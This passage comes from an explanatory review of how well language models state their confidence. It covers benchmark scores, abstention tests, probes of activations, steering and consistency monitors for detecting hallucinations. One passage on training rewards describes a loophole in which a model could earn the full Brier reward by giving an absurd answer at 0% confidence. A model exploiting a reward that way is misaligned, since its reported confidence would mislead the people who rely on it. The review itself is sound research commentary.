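| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard setting | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
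| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the random baseline, but its confidence still carried some information, because it scored better than it would have by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the individual confidence numbers were about as useful as the overall accuracy alone. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the only model whose stated confidence was much less useful than its overall accuracy. Nearly all of its confidence numbers were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, but its accuracy hardly changed with the number it gave.

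Flash-Lite was also one of Google's newest models in the test, and it did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models, so newer models aren't always better calibrated. Size is a better guide here, since the larger model of each generation had the lower Brier score. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the highest. Scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs, so the last two are indistinguishable.

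The comparison with people is based on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's score matches those of the best models, but it reflects a mix of memory, search and working under time pressure, and another person might have scored quite differently. One person's score is not enough to show that models now judge their own answers as well as people do.

The "unknowable" questions have a different flaw. The models usually reported 25% confidence, as someone with no information should, but the stronger ones guessed right far more than a quarter of the time. The volunteer got 28%, close to chance. Either the wrong options were less plausible than intended or the models could infer something about the setting. The stronger models therefore lost points for reporting that they didn't know, which most users would welcome. The prompt may have encouraged them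 to answer 25, since it defines 25 as a random guess among four options.

Refusals make the scores harder to interpret for word-lookup questions, the group closest to factual recall. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models declined many of these questions, mostly on copyright grounds. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions, and the researchers replaced refusals with random answers, which partly account for its respectable Brier score of 0.133.

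### When a model may decline to answer

A model can also express doubt by not answering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the *AA-Omniscience* test around that choice for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

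A second model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four groups, the test reports

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

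hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt doesn't state this threshold, so a model has to apply its own cutoff for "confident".

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not among all the answers it gave. It therefore describes what happens when the model lacks the answer.

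In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and removed questions that had become too easy. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

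Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but when it lacked the answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Its accuracy was 68%, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so 22% of its replies were wrong. That is about 69% of the 32% of questions it failed to get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.

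The September results allow a check on this method. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave the same model an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. The same steps give a hallucination rate of 24/33, or 73%, which is close to the 72.6% that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 1 September.

By similar arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

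| Version 1.1, from published scores by arithmetic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |
| Right, as a share of all right or wrong answers | 76% | 93% |

Someone who reads an answer doesn't know whether the model had the fact, so the last row matters most to them. Claude Fable 5.1 could answer more questions, but a definite answer from Gemini 4 Carbon was more likely to be true. Models achieve that reliability by leaving more questions unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon, which had a rate of 4%, doesn't have one of the three best net scores, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

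Accuracy on this test has risen quickly, but models can evidently learn more facts without getting better at abstaining when they don't know the answer. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that no model got more than 39% of the original questions right and that only three of 36 had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the best accuracy, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the original questions right, with a hallucination rate in the same range. Its developer's previous model, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Artificial Analysis noted that the newer model's extra right answers and extra wrong ones cancelled out in the net score.

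These rates are for hard questions. The question-writing agent tested drafts on models from several leading developers to make sure the set was difficult, so error rates on everyday questions should be lower. The test also has a weakness, because a model that never answered would score zero, which would have placed it fourth in the original ranking. However, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

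According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test is now one of nine in the company's overall index of model intelligence. This qualifies the earlier argument that scoreboards reward guessing, because a developer who wants to rank high on the index has at least some reason to make a model abstain.

### Why the number depends on how one asks

Two recent experiments found that a model's stated confidence depends partly on how the request is worded.

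Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model rates an answer differently when the answer appears to be its own. They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They showed each model a question and one of its four options as the answer. The same answer text appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn.

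They then measured confidence in three ways. One was P(True), the probability a model gives, when asked afterwards, that a particular answer is true. The others were a percentage and a rating on a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Every model's confidence was higher on all three measures when the answer appeared to be its own. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and a little over 26 for the verbal scale, the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 26%". Individual results ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B's verbal ratings.

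Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, but the model need not have produced the answer. They put all four options into the model's turn one after another, and the model would have chosen at most one of them. The answer's position in the conversation raises the model's confidence. Michael and colleagues did something similar in their HaluEval prompt, telling the model that it had already answered the question and asking how likely its "old answer" was to be right. Some of the 17-point overconfidence on that set may come from this wording.

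One way to counter the bias might be to present a model's answer as though the user had proposed it, then ask the model to rate it. In the experiment this reduced the ECE by 0.10 on average for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for the verbal scale. But the models had to rate every option, so three of every four answers in the test were wrong by design. On such a set, lowering confidence across the board brings it closer to the models' actual accuracy, even if it doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. When a model is right 95% of the time, the same reframing could make it underconfident.

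Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that a model's confidence in an unfamiliar claim goes up simply because the claim is in the prompt. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. These can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%, but a user who asks only about 1980 wouldn't see the conflict.

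Their method brings the conflict into view. The model first produces distractors, which are alternative answers that compete with its own. It then rates each one in a separate request, and the method divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

adjusted confidence = f(answer) / max(1, f(answer) + Σ w × f(distractor))

Here f is the confidence the model gives to each claim. The weight w, which a separate program computes, shrinks towards zero for a distractor that repeats another or doesn't contradict the original answer. If a model gives 60% to each of three birth years, the adjusted confidence is 0.6/1.8, or 33%. If it gives 90% to one year and 5% to each of the others, the confidences add up to 1, so the adjusted confidence is still 90%.

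The researchers tested the premise on Qwen3-8B with 1,000 trivia questions and ten candidate answers to each. Total confidence across the candidates had a higher mean and median when the model's answer was wrong, which fits their explanation. But for many wrong answers the total was close to zero because the model had rated every candidate as unlikely. The raw numbers also bunched at the top of the scale. So many wrong answers had the maximum confidence that any usable cut-off accepted 24% of them.

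The full method averages the adjusted confidence with the agreement among several sampled answers. Compared with the best alternative, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 0.092 on the harder SimpleQA. With ten requests per question, it did better than measuring agreement alone with a hundred. The improvement should be smallest for a firmly learned mistake. If a model gives 95% confidence to a common misconception and almost none to the alternatives, the total is near 1, so dividing by it barely changes the model's confidence in the misconception.

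Both experiments imply that a stated confidence of 90% depends partly on the model's information about the question and partly on how the conversation presented the answer. Only asking again with a different framing can show how much the presentation contributed.

### Training models to state their confidence better

Pretrained models are fairly well calibrated when they answer multiple-choice questions, but post-training undoes much of this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after their developers tuned them to follow instructions, using the probability of the answer token as the measure of confidence. Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 before tuning to 0.22 after it, when the tuned models were tested in their normal chat format, although accuracy also rose by almost 5 percentage points. Tuning accounted for about 0.13 of the 0.16 increase in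 ECE, and the chat format for the rest. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, but only from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B.

The tuned models were also poorly calibrated when asked to state their confidence in every option as a percentage. In chat format, their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.71, worse than that of their pretrained counterparts in every case. These figures are high partly because three quarters of the options were wrong.

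Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues review several explanations for models' overconfidence. Leng and others (2025) found that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct, so a language model trained on those scores becomes overconfident. Xiao and others (2025) describe a "preference collapse", in which a model trained towards one preferred answer stops assigning probability to other answers that may be correct.

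Each explanation has led to a remedy. Leng and others adjust the reward model so that it no longer scores answers higher just for sounding confident, and Xiao and others add calibration to the objective during further training. Luo and others use the pretrained version of a model, which is still well calibrated, to correct the confidence of the tuned version. Lin and others had already trained a model in 2022 to put into words probabilities that tracked its accuracy.

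A more direct approach puts calibration into the reward itself. Stating the true probability of being right minimises the expected Brier score, but the score fails as a reward if used alone. Suppose the reward is −(p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance q of being right earns −q(1 − q) on average. This is highest when q is either 1 or 0, so the model could get the full reward by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

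Adding a point for correctness removes this loophole. With a reward of

y − (p − y)²

honest reporting earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. This rises with q, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its actual chance of being right.

The guarantee covers only the questions used in training, for which the developer must have verified answers. A model can get most of this reward by learning how often it is right on each kind of question in the training set. That would improve its ECE on similar questions, but it would do little to help the model spot its own errors or stay calibrated on kinds of questions that the training set left out.

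ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with many kinds of unanswerable question, which found that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining and lead to confident hallucinations. A method that works on LifeEval, where every question has a calculable probability, may not work on questions that the model should answer by saying it doesn't know.

### "90% sure" on an unfamiliar kind of question

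The same confidence level can mean very different things, even for one model. Michael and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's average confidence was close to 90% on four of the question sets.

| Question set | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 95% | 95% |
| SAT-EN | 86% | 92% |
| BoolQ | 91% | 79% |
| LSAT-AR | 90% | 38% |

A user who had tried this model only on science questions would have found its confidence trustworthy and then been badly misled by it on the logic puzzles. Newer models would presumably do better on these sets, but other questions are still hard for them, and the user often can't tell which. A question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model, since models can solve problems that defeat most people and still fail at tasks that most people find simple.

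For most of the models in these studies, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, so among answers of the same kind from the same model, those at 60% deserve checking before those at 90%. This ordering doesn't help with a model like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose accuracy barely varied with the confidence it stated. Even where the ordering holds, "90% sure" on an unfamiliar kind of question does not justify believing that the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

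The only way to learn how far to trust a model's stated confidence is to check some of its answers. If a user checks 30 answers that a model gave with 90% confidence and finds 27 right, the standard error is about 5 points, so the true rate is probably between 80% and 97%. If only 15 are right, the model's true rate on questions of this kind is nearer to 50%. A sample of 30 is enough to tell these two cases apart, and the result holds as long as the model, the wording of the request and the kind of question stay the same.

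## Do a model's internal signals separate true answers from false ones?

A model's stated confidence is generated text, and it may leave out information in the model about which answers are doubtful. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people reading the models' explanations did. Researchers have therefore examined token probabilities and the activations that produce them.

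### Token probability and P(True)

Token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, so it is split between "Washington" and "George Washington" even when both are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by having models from the AI company Anthropic answer multiple-choice questions by letter. If option B is Washington, the probability of "B" covers every way of naming him.

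In this format, their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with size across four models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Both calibration and accuracy got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". This matters for ordinary use because people who ask a chatbot an open question don't give it a list of options that is sure to include the right answer.

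For open questions, the model judged its own sampled answers with P(True). This score separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic and programming problems, and larger models did better. Adding worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. Showing the model several of its sampled answers before asking it to judge one also helped. Wang and Stengel-Eskin later used distractors in a similar way.

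The models tended to rate their own answers as too plausible, because a model is likely to give a high probability to an answer sampled from it. The prompts used in 2022 had no separate turns, so a model couldn't tell its own text from anyone else's. The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in chat models is therefore a separate source of overconfidence.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, their chance of answering it correctly, which the researchers call P(IK), for "I know". A model trained this way on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on them. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document that contained the answer. To test whether P(IK) only reflects how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared two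 models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that P(IK) is partly specific to the model.

### Calibration before and after preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that post-training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. The report plots GPT-4's confidence in each answer option against its accuracy on part of MMLU, and the two match closely only before post-training.

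Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing a year earlier in models trained on human preferences, and found that a single adjustment repaired much of it. A model computes a raw score z for each option and converts the scores to probabilities. The adjustment divides every score by a number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

p(option i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and T = 2.5, 99% confidence becomes 86% and 90% becomes 71%. The answers stay in the same order in this case, so the adjustment changes calibration but not AUROC. Since it worked fairly well on several tests, preference training had probably distorted the scale of these models' confidence more than its ranking.

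The newer comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues confirms that tuning harms calibration, though much more in some models than in others. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a correction that leaves the tuned model's parameters unchanged, but warns that better calibration may make users trust answers that are still wrong.

### One answer, several token probabilities

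Studies disagree about whether token probability or stated confidence is the better sign of accuracy. Kim and Kang (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that this is partly because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, which differs between studies.

The researchers tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations. A prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict fixed, and computed the probability of that same answer after three different prompts, using the length correction described earlier. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

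| Confidence signal for the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability with the bare question, but usually worse with the original prompt. The AUROC of token probability was higher with the original prompt than with the bare question in all 20 combinations.

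The ECE column doesn't show an equally large change in average token probability, which was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the original prompt. Average token probability was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt, so opposite errors produced nearly the same average ECE.

A chat model given only a question often begins with a full sentence, so a name alone is an unlikely opening whether or not it is correct. This is probably why the ranking is worse. Most of the difference disappeared when Kim and Kang added an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence. Moving the word "Answer:" had little effect.

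Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer lowered the average token probability by 46 percentage points with the original prompt. The rule for marking answers right can also change the comparison. Requiring an exact match with the reference changed the ECE gap between the two signals by 0.181 when the token probability came from the bare question, but by only 0.005 when it came from the original prompt. Stricter marking lowers measured accuracy, which brings it closer to a token probability that was already too low.

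Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang had models rate answers supplied to them. On trivia questions, the models gave the reference spelling of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than the first accepted alternative. Across the question sets, they gave a correct answer only 6 points more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They rated the correct answer lower in 22% of these pairs and equal in 46%. With half credit for ties, choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

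The effect of the prompt also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when the models chose among lettered options, where the prompt never changed which signal had the higher AUROC. The study covers short answers from open models that don't reason before answering, so it doesn't show how much the prompt matters in other cases. If a system uses token probability to decide which answers to withhold, a cut-off or temperature chosen under one prompt can fail under another.

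### Reading correctness from activations

A model computes token probabilities in the last step of its computation, and earlier steps may contain information that those probabilities don't reflect. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) describes an early recipe. The researchers collect true and false statements on several topics, feed them to the model one at a time and record the activations at one layer. These form a vector **a**, a list of d numbers, where d is typically in the thousands. The researchers then train a classifier to predict from **a** whether the statement is true. The simplest kind is linear:

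score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

Training the probe adjusts its weights w and constant b so that true statements get high scores, and leaves the language model unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie along it. A fair test uses statements that were not used to train the probe.

Azaria and Mitchell reported success with a probe of this type in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Duan, Yang and Tam found in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) that the activations of LLaMA models differ between genuine and made-up answers. Orgad and others drew a similar conclusion in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), which later researchers often cite for the gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs. If a probe can pick out errors in unhedged answers, the activations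 for those errors must differ from the activations for right answers.

A probe that separates true answers from false ones may not be detecting truth. It learns any feature that correlates with the labels in its training set, such as how familiar a topic is, and may fail on new questions where that feature no longer correlates with truth. Experiments therefore need controls. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) ran one in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which asks the narrower question of whether the right answer can be found in a model's intermediate activations when the model gives a wrong one.

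Researchers gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and examined the cases where the model ranked another token above the first token of the right answer. They counted an error as readable if, in the middle layers, the right token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces. They calculated the scores with three methods. The first applies the model's own final output step to an earlier layer, the second does the same after correcting for known distortions, and the third uses a trained probe.

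The right answer was readable in 23% to 43% of errors, depending on the model and which of the three methods was used. The trained probe found it in 27% to 31% of errors. An identical probe trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15%, close to the roughly 11% expected by chance with eight alternatives. Each method missed the right answer in most errors, and all three found it in only 10% to 16%.

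Ruscio and Thompson caution that reading an answer from a model's internal signals is not the same as finding a belief. Their test also couldn't be used to detect errors, because it needs the right answer to compare with the others.

The same paper shows that a small change inside the model can alter the answer. When the researchers raised the final layer's support for the right token to its typical level in successful answers, the model chose the right first token in 83% to 92% of errors, but only 31% to 38% of the full answers were then correct. Another experiment used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Copying activations from the successful version into the failing one restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the activations came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs per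 model, but they show that some errors occur even though the model can produce the fact when asked another way.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose that a model encodes correctness and stated confidence separately. This would explain why stated confidence doesn't reflect correctness better, even if the model's activations contain information about it. Their work used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

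Each model attempted every question 50 times, and its accuracy on a question was the share of attempts it got right. One linear probe predicted this accuracy from the model's activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. Another predicted the model's stated confidence from its activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating. On held-out questions, the probes for the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

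The researchers then compared the directions of the two probes by their cosine similarity:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the directions are nearly perpendicular.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A cosine similarity near 0 therefore shows that the probes are not aligned, but not that the model actively separates the two signals. Miao and Ungar checked this by comparing sets of ten predictive directions for confidence and for accuracy. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, depending on the layer, compared with 79° for random sets. The result also depends on how one defines the directions. When the researchers instead subtracted average activations for low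 confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 at one layer.

It fell to −0.63 when a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that working on a problem distorts the model's assessment of it. But their joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request for a solution alone seems to reverse the relationship, so reasoning may not be the cause.

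To test whether the confidence direction affects what a model writes, researchers added a multiple of it to the activations during generation, a technique called steering. Stated confidence rose when the multiple was positive and fell when it was negative. Directions found in pretrained models also worked in the tuned versions, so post-training had evidently not erased them. In the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence averaged 88% without steering, and steering could lower this to 11% or raise it to 96%.

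Finally, the researchers used the accuracy probe to predict the model's chance of success on each question, then steered the model by the amount that should make its stated confidence match that prediction. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, this gave the following results.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
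| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement ranges from 3.4 to 10.6 times, wider than the "4–7×" in the paper's summary. Miao and Ungar conclude that models state their confidence badly because they fail to read out information they have, not because they lack knowledge. The steering results support the first part of this conclusion. The second part is less well supported, because the accuracy probe left at least 45% of the variance unexplained. A model that reported the probe's prediction perfectly would still misjudge many questions.

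The probe also makes its prediction before the model answers. If a model gets a problem right in half of its 50 attempts, the right and wrong attempts all receive the same score. The calibration figures compare average confidence on a question with the share of attempts that were right, so a score of 50% on such a problem counts as perfectly calibrated. A user can use the score to see which questions the model is likely to get wrong, but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

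A model can also be trained to act on its chance of success. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. They measured the decisions with macro F1, which averages a score for each of the two choices that penalises both misses and false alarms; 1 is perfect. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 when it was only instructed to decide and 0.80 after reinforcement learning. Decisions based on the probability of the least likely token in a finished answer scored 0.76. The trained model was only slightly better than this simple signal, but it saved computation by deciding without writing an answer. On science questions, the six models scored only 0.57 to 0.69 after reinforcement learning.

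### Errors that follow a learned association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal signals detect errors well when the model has nothing to recall, but badly when it draws on a real association that is wrong for the question. An example of the first kind is a model with no information about Brenda Johnston completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Asked the same about Barack Obama, a model might make the second kind of error and write "Chicago", because his name and Chicago often appear together in its training data.

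The same association can also produce a true statement, such as that Obama taught law in Chicago. (The paper's example of a true completion is that he studied there, but this is the same kind of mistake, since he went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.) If recall works the same way for true and false statements, the activations may look alike.

The Obama and Chicago example is only an illustration. The experiments used 12,293 incomplete sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, with reference answers from Wikidata. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed each sentence with the most likely tokens.

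To sort the wrong answers, the researchers used a four-step procedure that intervenes on attention, the part of a model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a model completes a sentence about Obama, its early layers build up information at the position of his name, attention in the middle layers passes this to the last word of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into an answer.

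1. Run the model normally and record P, its probabilities for the next token.
2. Block attention from the person's name, run the model again and record the new probabilities Q.
3. Measure how much the probabilities changed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if P and Q are identical.
4. Compare the change with the average change for right answers. Call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its change is larger, and an unassociated hallucination if it isn't.

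The divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log[Q(x)/M(x)]

LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so associated hallucinations made up 16% of its errors. The researchers trained probes on several parts of the activations and also tested simpler signals. Each test used equal numbers of right answers and errors of one kind.

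| Signal, LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| The person's popularity, from Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

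Mistral showed the same pattern. Popularity is measured without access to the model, yet for unassociated errors it does about as well as token probability. This fits Cheang and colleagues' argument that these signals mostly show whether the model has learned something about the person. For associated errors, token probability and popularity are no better than chance.

Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse questions that led to associated errors than questions it could answer. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions that led to them.

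### How far the result reaches

Part of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They classed an error as associated only if it depended on the person's name more than the average right answer does. They therefore selected errors that resemble right answers in their dependence on the name, and a related signal, such as attention to the name, was bound to separate the two poorly. They acknowledge this for attention and offer other interventions as independent evidence. When they corrupted the activations at the name or at the last word, the changes were again similar for associated errors and right answers.

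The probe on the last token is a better test because it could use any difference in the activations, including one unrelated to attention. Its AUROC for associated errors was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is poor for a detector but clearly above chance. The activations therefore contain some information that separates these errors from right answers, and a probe trained on more than the 2,000 examples used here might extract more. The result supports the word "mainly" in the paper's subtitle, *Internal States Mainly Reflect Knowledge Recall Rather Than Truthfulness*, but not the stronger claim that activations contain no information about truth.

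An answer can also depend on a name without the model having learned an association like the one between Obama and Chicago. A father often shares his child's surname, so a model that knows nothing about a person could still use the name to guess the father's. Blocking attention to the name would change that guess, so if it was wrong, it would count as an associated error. If this were common, associated errors should be frequent for obscure people. But in the least popular of the paper's three groups of subjects for LLaMA, which contains about a third of them, only 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, 14% were associated errors, 34% were unassociated errors and 52% were correct. Learned associations are therefore the more likely explanation for most associated errors, although nobody checked which names appear together in the training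 data.

The two models are small, and they completed short sentences about four types of fact without reasoning first. Larger models might encode more about whether an association answers the question, and reasoning could let a model compare Obama's birthplace with the places where he worked. Cheang and colleagues mention that other researchers have begun to study the activations of reasoning models. Ruscio and Thompson tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, but also on short factual answers. For long answers, the probe would also need a label for each claim, since one paragraph can contain correct claims and both kinds of error.

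For LLaMA, the results allow a rough estimate of how many errors a good detector would leave. If it removed every unassociated error about people in the most popular group and kept everything else, 66 of every 100 answers would remain, and 14 of those 66 (21%) would be wrong. Cheang and colleagues also report a detector setting that catches 60% of associated errors and passes 68% of right answers. If those rates held for this group, applying it to the 66 remaining answers would lower the share of wrong ones to about 14%, but would also discard 17 of the 52 right answers.

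## What errors do monitors of contradiction and disagreement catch, and what do they miss?

Unlike a probe, a coherence monitor needs only text. If a question has one right answer and a model gives two conflicting ones, at least one must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without looking anything up. Even a reader who knew nothing about Kalai could have spotted an error from the three different titles that a chatbot gave for his dissertation. For computer code, researchers have proved that disagreement between programs sets a lower limit on the error rate.

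Monitors differ in what they compare.

| What the monitor compares | Example of a conflict |
|---|---|
| Sentences within one text | A report dates a company's founding to 1998 and later to 2001 |
| Repeated answers to one question | Ten requests for a person's birthplace produce three cities |
| Answers to logically related questions | A model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing |
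| Answers from different models | One model names Portland as the birthplace and another names Denver |

Agreement among answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct, since they may all repeat the same mistake. A monitor can catch errors only if they vary from one answer to the next, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Checking a passage against other samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes a monitor for long answers. A model trained on many texts about Lionel Messi will almost always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer". It spreads its probability over many professions for "John Smith is a", so repeated answers will differ. SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence for that variation.

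1. Ask the model for a passage, with settings that make it choose highly probable text.
2. Send the same request N more times, with settings that let the wording and content vary. The researchers used N = 20.
3. Compare each sentence of the original passage with each of the N new passages.
4. Average the results to get a score for the sentence, from 0 (consistent with the samples) to 1 (inconsistent).

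One of the five versions of the third step prompts a language model to answer whether each new passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If the answer is "no" for 14 of the 20 passages and "yes" for the other six, the score is 0.7.

Another version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It computes

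P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)]

where z_c and z_e are the classifier's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. The other three versions compare similarity of wording, answers to multiple-choice questions about the passage, and the sentence's probability under a simple model of word sequences built from the samples.

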